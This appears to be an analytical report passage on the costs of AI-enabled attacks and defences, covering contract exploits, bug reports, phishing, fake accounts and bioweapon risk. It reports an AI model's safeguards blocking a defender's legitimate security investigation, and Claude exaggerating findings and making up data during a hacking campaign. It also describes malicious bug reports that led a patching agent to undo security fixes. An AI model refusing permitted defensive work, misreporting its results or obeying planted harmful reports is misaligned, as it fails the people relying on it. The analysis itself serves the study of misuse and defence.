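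Newer studies suggest that the cost of scanning has fallen. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 scanned 2,849 recently launched contracts for $3,476 and found two unknown flaws, together worth $3,694. A thief would have made $218 after the scanning cost, while a bounty hunter paid a tenth of the flaws' value would have lost about $3,100. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tested agents on contracts with known flaws. DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model, cost 37 cents per case and achieved an exploit score of 36.6%. The last row of the table uses that score as the chance of finding a flaw, again with an assumed rate of one flawed contract in 1,000.

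| Source | Cost per contract, allowing for missed flaws | Thief breaks even at | Bounty hunter breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Zhou, 2025 | $6 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | $1.22 | $1,700 | $17,000 |
| *CyberChainBench*, June 2026 | $1 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The gap stays at a factor of ten because cheaper scanning doesn't change the size of the bounty. But thieves now target contracts holding a few thousand dollars, which were once not worth attacking, while bounty hunters still have little reason to check them.

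More expensive models were not always better at exploiting contracts. Claude Opus 4.7 had an exploit score of 42.3% at $4.45 per case, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% at $14.92. The agents were worse at patching contracts than at exploiting them. The best patching score fell from 22.6% on easy cases to 11.1% on hard ones, while the top models' exploit scores stayed above 25% on hard cases. Patching is arguably harder, because a patch has to stop the theft without breaking anything else. Owners often can't change a contract at all once it is on the blockchain.

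However, success on test cases does not always carry over to real thefts. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the best agent scored 61.1% on prepared tasks. Five agents then spent up to six hours each on 22 contracts that thieves had robbed, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents struggled to combine loans, approvals and transactions across several contracts. *CyberChainBench* also drew on real incidents, but it appeared three months later. Its results could differ because it included newer models such as GPT-5.5, or because the incidents and test conditions were different, so the break-even values in the last row are rough.

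### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has made finding flaws in ordinary software cheap for defenders too. DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge contest in August 2025, using programs with planted flaws. The seven teams' automated systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, at about $152 per task. The organisers already knew where the flaws were, so nobody had to spend time deciding whether a finding was real.

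Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is an example of a well-staffed defender using such tools. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. One release included 271 fixes for flaws found with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not generally available. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws that major organisations disclosed in June 2026, 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos.

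A fix protects users only after they install it. Suppose a flaw costs $150 to find, and an engineer paid $50 an hour needs 20 hours to confirm it, repair it and release the fix. If 10,000 companies then each spend an hour installing the update, at the same rate, installation costs $500,000. Finding the flaw for free would reduce the overall cost by only 0.03%. Firefox avoids most of the installation cost because it normally updates itself, but a hospital or factory may have to test each update and stop its machines to install it. Attackers can use the flaw in the meantime, and a published fix can help them find it.

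In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), three security experts similarly said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Mozilla's fixes show that this is not true of every organisation, and the number of disclosed flaws doesn't show how long users take to install the fixes.

### Reports of flaws that don't exist

Searching for flaws with AI also produces false reports, which maintainers have to check. In early 2026 curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying bug bounties. It had received a record number of reports in 2025, but only 5% were valid, down from a long-term rate of 15%. If each report takes half an hour to check and a maintainer's time is worth $50 an hour, the cost of finding one valid report rose from about $170 to $500.

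The sender's costs are negligible by comparison. If an AI-written report costs one cent and a bounty pays $500, sending reports is profitable as long as more than one in 50,000 succeeds. Submission forms, attempts to recognise AI-written text and checks on reporters' reputations had not solved curl's problem. Curl then ended the bounty, but Happe and colleagues report that the number of submissions did not fall, so many reporters may have wanted credit more than money.

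The quality of the reports then improved. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, said the maintainers now spent "multiple hours a day looking at good bug reports", and they began using AI tools themselves. Better reports are more useful to the project, but they also take more work than false ones, because the maintainers have to fix the bugs as well as read the reports.

### Does defence cost a thousand times more?

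Happe and colleagues also cite a finding that attacking costs roughly a thousand times less than defending. It comes from an experiment in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus and colleagues, 2025). Some projects let an AI agent read bug reports and write patches. The researchers used a small model to write 51 reports that asked for harmful changes, such as undoing an earlier security fix. For 46 of them, the agent wrote a patch that did what the attacker wanted.

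| Step | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| Writing one malicious report | $0.0003 |
| Checking one report with the best single filter | $0.0027 |
| Having the agent write one patch | $0.87 |

The defence cost here is the cost of the filter, about nine times that of an attack. The three orders of magnitude come from the 87 cents it costs to run the repair agent, which is about 2,900 times the cost of writing a report. That doesn't count as a defence cost because the project would pay it for an honest report too.

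Both ratios leave out human time. The filter caught 24 of the 51 malicious reports and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 genuine ones. Suppose a project receives 100 genuine reports for every malicious one and pays someone $50 an hour to check false alarms, which take ten minutes each. Filtering the 101 reports costs 27 cents, and checking the three false alarms costs $25. The defender then spends more than 80,000 times as much as the attacker, although the attacker's figure excludes the work of designing the malicious reports.

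When an attack is this cheap, the ratio is a poor measure of who is winning. A thousandfold increase would bring the cost of a report to 30 cents, which would hardly deter someone who hopes to hide a weakness in widely used software. The attacker's chance of success matters more, and it depends on whether anyone accepts the harmful patch. Two experts who examined the reports thought that a person who investigated them properly could stop most of the attacks.

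Happe and colleagues also say that automated defences detect only about 62% of these attacks. That figure is for all the filters combined, and the best single filter caught 47%. Przymus and colleagues warn that combining the filters may cause too many false alarms for everyday use.

### What attackers have done

Happe and colleagues reviewed reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on criminals caught using the companies' models. Attackers mainly used the models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, debugging malware and writing phishing messages, and rarely for new kinds of attack.

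AI played a larger role in later cases. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. It said Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the hackers had to check its results, just as curl's maintainers had to check false reports. Happe and colleagues list two cases from July 2026: a ransomware operation run entirely by a language model, and an automated break-in at Thailand's finance ministry.

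*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers reportedly used AI. By 17 November 2026 it contained 289.

| Year | Reported incidents | AI did some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The list contains 146 cases graded as confirmed, 110 as having strong evidence and 33 as suspected. Only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers, and even a confirmed case may rely on a single AI developer's account. Some of the growth may come from companies looking harder for AI use and reporting it more often.

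Figures for attacks in general are also incomplete. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public. Ali and Hicks found that British operators of essential services reported 30 cyberattacks under a mandatory scheme for 2024, while the national cybersecurity agency recorded 89 significant ones in its 2024 reporting year. Multiplying the 289 AI cases by 33 to account for unpublicized incidents would be wrong, because nobody knows whether AI cases become public as often as others.

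Headlines based on industry data need similar care. A link to AI can be as slight as a gang using a chatbot to polish an email, so the headline of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) doesn't show that AI carries out most ransomware attacks. Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) covers figures from the insurance broker Marsh showing that businesses reported more incidents as AI improved, but the timing doesn't show that AI caused the rise. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* found no detectable increase among individuals between polls in June and September 2026. The Marsh and Edelman findings could both be correct if attackers use AI mainly against companies.

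Official scam statistics can't settle the question either. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over lost nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. In Federal Trade Commission data, reports of impersonation scams with large losses more than quadrupled in this age group between 2020 and 2024. AI cannot explain the start of that rise, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Neither figure shows how many of the scams used AI.

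The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that AI increases the reach and speed of traditional attacks, but that there are no widely accepted criteria for measuring how well generative AI attacks or defends. In one of its examples, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to break into devices in February 2026. He relied on stolen passwords and on devices protected only by a weak password, so an ordinary second login step would have blocked much of the attack.

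AI safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus model, but the model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked its requests, so it had to switch to an open-weight model.

### When AI gets cheaper for both sides

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of reaching 75% on a difficult science exam fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about 5-fold a year after two years.

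Other estimates are lower, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given test score | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | Price of a given level of performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence* | Price adjusted for the model's quality | About 2-fold |
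| Zhu | Buyer's cost per completed task | None recently |

The cost per task stopped falling because newer models generate more text when reasoning through each task. A phisher who only needs emails as good as those of 2024 benefits from the 13-fold fall. An attacker or defender who always needs the newest model because the other side has it may save nothing.

An email in the phishing trial costs 5 cents to produce and earns $1.73 when it arrives, so it stops being profitable once a filter blocks 97.1% of such emails. If the AI's share of the cost fell 13-fold, from 4 cents to 0.3 cents, the filter would have to block 99.2%. Further cuts in the price of AI would make little difference, because most of the remaining cost is the one cent for domains.

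The same trial tested AI as a filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Because the trial included so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would be far too high for everyday use. The defender also has to pay to check every legitimate email, though that cost falls too as AI gets cheaper.

Cheaper AI therefore helps both sides, but it helps more where most of the cost is labour that AI can replace. If AI takes over work that makes up 99% of the cost, at a negligible price, the total falls 100-fold. If that work makes up half the cost, the total halves. AI cut the cost of a tailored phishing email from $19.37 to 5 cents because research and writing had been nearly the whole cost. Even if AI finds the flaws in a company's software for free, the company still pays people to confirm the flaws,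 fix them and install the fixes.

Attackers also have to spend time turning a click into money, for example by emptying an account and moving the funds through other people's accounts. The trial's profit estimates leave out this time. If it takes two hours per victim at the Russian wage, it adds about 14 cents per email sent, nearly three times the cost of producing the email.

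## What the earlier contests suggest about AI misuse

AI reduces labour costs more easily than other costs, so forecasts of AI misuse depend on which costs remain and who bears them. Most of them rest on reasoning, with little measurement, and the older contests over spam, fake accounts and payment fraud are therefore a useful check.

### Who might gain

Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, expect AI to bring in more criminals because it reduces the skill they need. They also expect the criminal market to become more concentrated, with a few large groups selling complete services to many small ones. A ransomware gang now depends on separate specialists for phishing, malware and dealing with victims, and it fails if any one of them does bad work. AI lets a gang do more of these jobs itself.

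Concentration could help defenders, because closing one large supplier would hurt many gangs at once. But a gang that no longer needs specialists gives the police fewer weak points to target. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a security company's own research, found that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine tasks. That fits the prediction of lower costs but is not evidence of concentration.

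Garg and Dev also predict that the gap between attackers and defenders will shrink, because the side that is behind has more to gain. Suppose one careless click lets an attacker into a company with 1,000 employees. If each employee has a 1% chance of clicking, he is almost certain to get in, and better emails can hardly help him. A filter that cuts each employee's chance to 0.01% cuts his success rate to about 10%. The attacker is the one behind at a company where he has to pass five separate checks. With a 50% chance at each, he succeeds 3% of the time, and if AI raises each chance to 80%, he succeeds 33% of the time.

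The prediction assumes that both sides adopt AI equally well, and several forecasters doubt they will. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software and have too few security staff to use new defences quickly. CSIS's *Who Pays?* adds that smaller organisations may not be able to afford the computing and staff that the strongest defensive models require.

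Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, expect attackers to move towards products with fewer users. Attackers used to look for one well-hidden flaw in a product with millions of users. AI can find thousands of easy flaws in products with thousands of users. If finding a flaw takes $5,000 of an expert's time, attacking a product with 2,000 users is worthwhile only if each user brings in more than $2.50. At $152, the cost per task in DARPA's 2025 contest, each user needs to bring in only about 8 cents. Products that small may have only one or two people to fix them.

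Other forecasters are more hopeful about defence. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that attackers will gain in the short term and defenders in the long term. Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds no single answer but points out that defenders design the systems, so they can slow down suspicious connections or require a person's approval before a program deletes critical files. These obstacles delay an attacker with a fast AI agent much more than they delay an honest user who deletes such files once a year. Lohn's hopes for defence depend on defenders fixing flaws as fast as AI finds them, so he wants governments to fund ways of updating software without shutting it down. A longer companion study, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), lists 44 expected effects, some of which help attackers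 and some defenders.

Hardening a defensive classifier usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, warned that a hardened malware detector becomes worse at recognising new malware.

### Trends that point both ways

*Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) reports that intruders typically spent more than 400 days in a company's network before anyone noticed in 2011, and now spend about a dozen. It also reports that the median time to fix a serious flaw fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024. Yet the median loss per incident is about 15 times as high as in 2008. Since then, large companies have become a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely. Most of that shift happened before criminals had language models, so AI would be adding to a trend that already favoured attacks on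 small firms.

Some of the indicators can be read as favoring either side. Attackers took 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and five days in 2023. Healey and Jain count this as progress because faster repairs may have forced attackers to hurry. But if attackers exploit a flaw after five days, a company that needs 37 days to fix it is exposed for 32 days. The five-day and 37-day figures cover different sets of flaws, so this comparison is rough. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) still refers to a "current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity".

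Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capable models to stay widely available and ask what will protect people if they do. They want a broad set of defences and call resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, "the most neglected component". That neglect may be ending, as Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience".

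### Which conditions carry over

Earlier defenders did well mostly under favourable conditions. Spam filters were useful even if they missed some messages, and users' reports gave them labelled examples. Yahoo could spread its costs over many accounts, sellers of counterfeit software depended on a few banks, and British banks had to refund scam victims.

| Condition | Scams | Fake accounts | Software exploitation | Help with mass-casualty weapons |
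|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small attacks | Mostly | Yes | Some small, some severe | No |
| Fast, visible outcomes | Often, but investment scams surface late | Partly, since accounts can sit idle | Partly | Almost none |
| Misses are tolerable | Usually | Usually | Depends on the victim | No |
| Bottleneck | Bank accounts | Phone numbers, but cheap ones | Few | Materials and perhaps laboratory skill |
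| One operator can spread the cost | Yes | Yes | For software that updates itself | Partly |
| Someone is liable | Banks, in Britain | Rarely | Rarely | Nobody could cover the loss |

Scams are the form of AI misuse most comparable to the earlier contests. A phishing email has to pass the recipient's filter whether a person or a model wrote it, and the criminal still needs an account to receive the money. These checks are weakest against investment fraud. Victims report it late and often pay in cryptocurrency, where no receiving bank can hold the payment.

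Fake accounts also resemble the older contests, but platforms have no strong way to limit them because phone verification codes are cheap in many countries. Missing fake accounts can also do more harm to an AI developer than to a social network. One account used to write spam does the developer little harm, but a network of accounts can copy enough of a model's answers to train a competitor.

For software exploitation, the answer depends on the victim. A browser that updates itself meets more of the conditions than a hospital that has to test and install each fix, and one successful break-in can stop the hospital treating patients. Closing merchant accounts doesn't affect ransomware gangs, and software makers' liability is weak. Healey and Jain think a 2003 complaint that software makers face "no real consequences" for poor quality is still true.

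None of the conditions fully holds for AI help with mass-casualty weapons. Even liability fails, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. If an attack could cause a thousand times that much damage, the threat of a lawsuit gives the company far too little reason to prevent it.

### Why a 3% miss rate can be a success or a failure

Suppose a spam filter lets through 3% of a million spam messages. At five seconds per message and $25 an hour, the 30,000 that arrive cost users about $1,040. A filter that missed 2% would save them about $350, though people would probably find either filter acceptable.

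*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the harm at the other extreme, where one person or a very small group uses a virus to start an epidemic. It puts the yearly chance at 0.15% without AI help, and at about 1% if AI enables many more science graduates to make viruses and helps them plan attacks, and if nobody adds protections. The increase corresponds to about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion. These figures are very uncertain, and the range for the 1% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the model, and their median estimate of the same risk was 0.6%.

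At Righetti's value per death, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, the model's central estimate, would cost about $21 trillion. That is as much as the value of the time people would lose over 14 years if spam were sent at its 2008 rate and none of it were filtered.

There would be very few attackers. Righetti assumes that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, which implies one serious attack roughly every 130 years without AI and every 20 years with it. A 3% miss rate would be excellent if it meant that only 3% of attackers ever got through, because that would remove nearly all the added risk.

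AI developers usually measure how often their safeguards fail per attempt, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, 100 attempts give him a 95% chance of getting through at least once, unless the developer closes his account first. A spammer who gets 3% of his messages through earns 3% of what he would if they all arrived, whereas someone who wants to build a weapon may need only one working method.

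The break-even rule doesn't apply to someone who wants to kill people. Making an attack harder stops him only once it requires more money, skill or patience than he has, so a 10% increase in its cost may change nothing.

The threshold calculation used for Meta's advertisers also fails here. If, to use invented figures, wrongly refusing a scientist cost $10 and answering a real attacker caused an expected loss of $1 billion, the developer should refuse whenever the chance of an attack exceeded one in 100 million. No classifier can estimate such small chances reliably, because its developer would need to know the outcomes of hundreds of millions of similar requests.

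British banks record hundreds of thousands of scams a year, but real examples of AI misuse are scarce. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses the five concerning biology cases that Anthropic published that September. Those are the cases the company noticed, so they can't show how many it missed. Developers must rely on invented examples and paid testers, who may not think of what a real attacker would do.

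### Bottlenecks outside the model

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that filters on AI models shouldn't be the main protection against misuse, because a model often lacks the information to determine what its output is for. A model that writes a persuasive email, for example, can't distinguish marketing from phishing. They would rather strengthen email filters and browser warnings, and address biological weapons at the point where people buy materials and equipment.

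The earlier contests give this argument some support. Closing merchant accounts did more lasting damage to sellers of counterfeit software than shutting down servers did to spammers. For scams, the equivalent is checking the accounts that receive the money, which works equally well even if the criminal uses an open-weight model with no filters.

For biological weapons, the possible bottlenecks are materials and laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can replace that skill. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models with the safety filters turned off, and the others had only the internet.

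Four of the 77 people with AI finished the central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. People with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks gave a rough estimate that their success rate was 1.4 times that of the group without AI, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

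That result describes models from mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so part of the apparent skill barrier was bad advice, which is disappearing. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection.

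The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak only to double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Presumably they expected other obstacles to remain, including the small number of people who want to cause an outbreak.

Materials may be a longer-lasting obstacle. Companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and what they are buying. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

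| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No particular change in AI | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected AI models and compulsory checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The protections remove about 90% of the added risk in this estimate. The headline result combines protected models and DNA checks, so it doesn't show which reduces the risk more. Most of the experts also thought a model would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025.

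Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted preferred to use both DNA checks and filters on AI models. Using both makes sense because either can fail. Righetti warns that future AI could help an attacker get around DNA checks, and filters don't stop an attacker who has a capable open-weight model.

Checks on DNA orders also need someone to enforce them. Gounder describes gaps in American DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research. Banks dropped spam merchants partly because a card network could fine the banks. A DNA supplier that loses customers by checking orders carefully needs a similar reason to keep checking.
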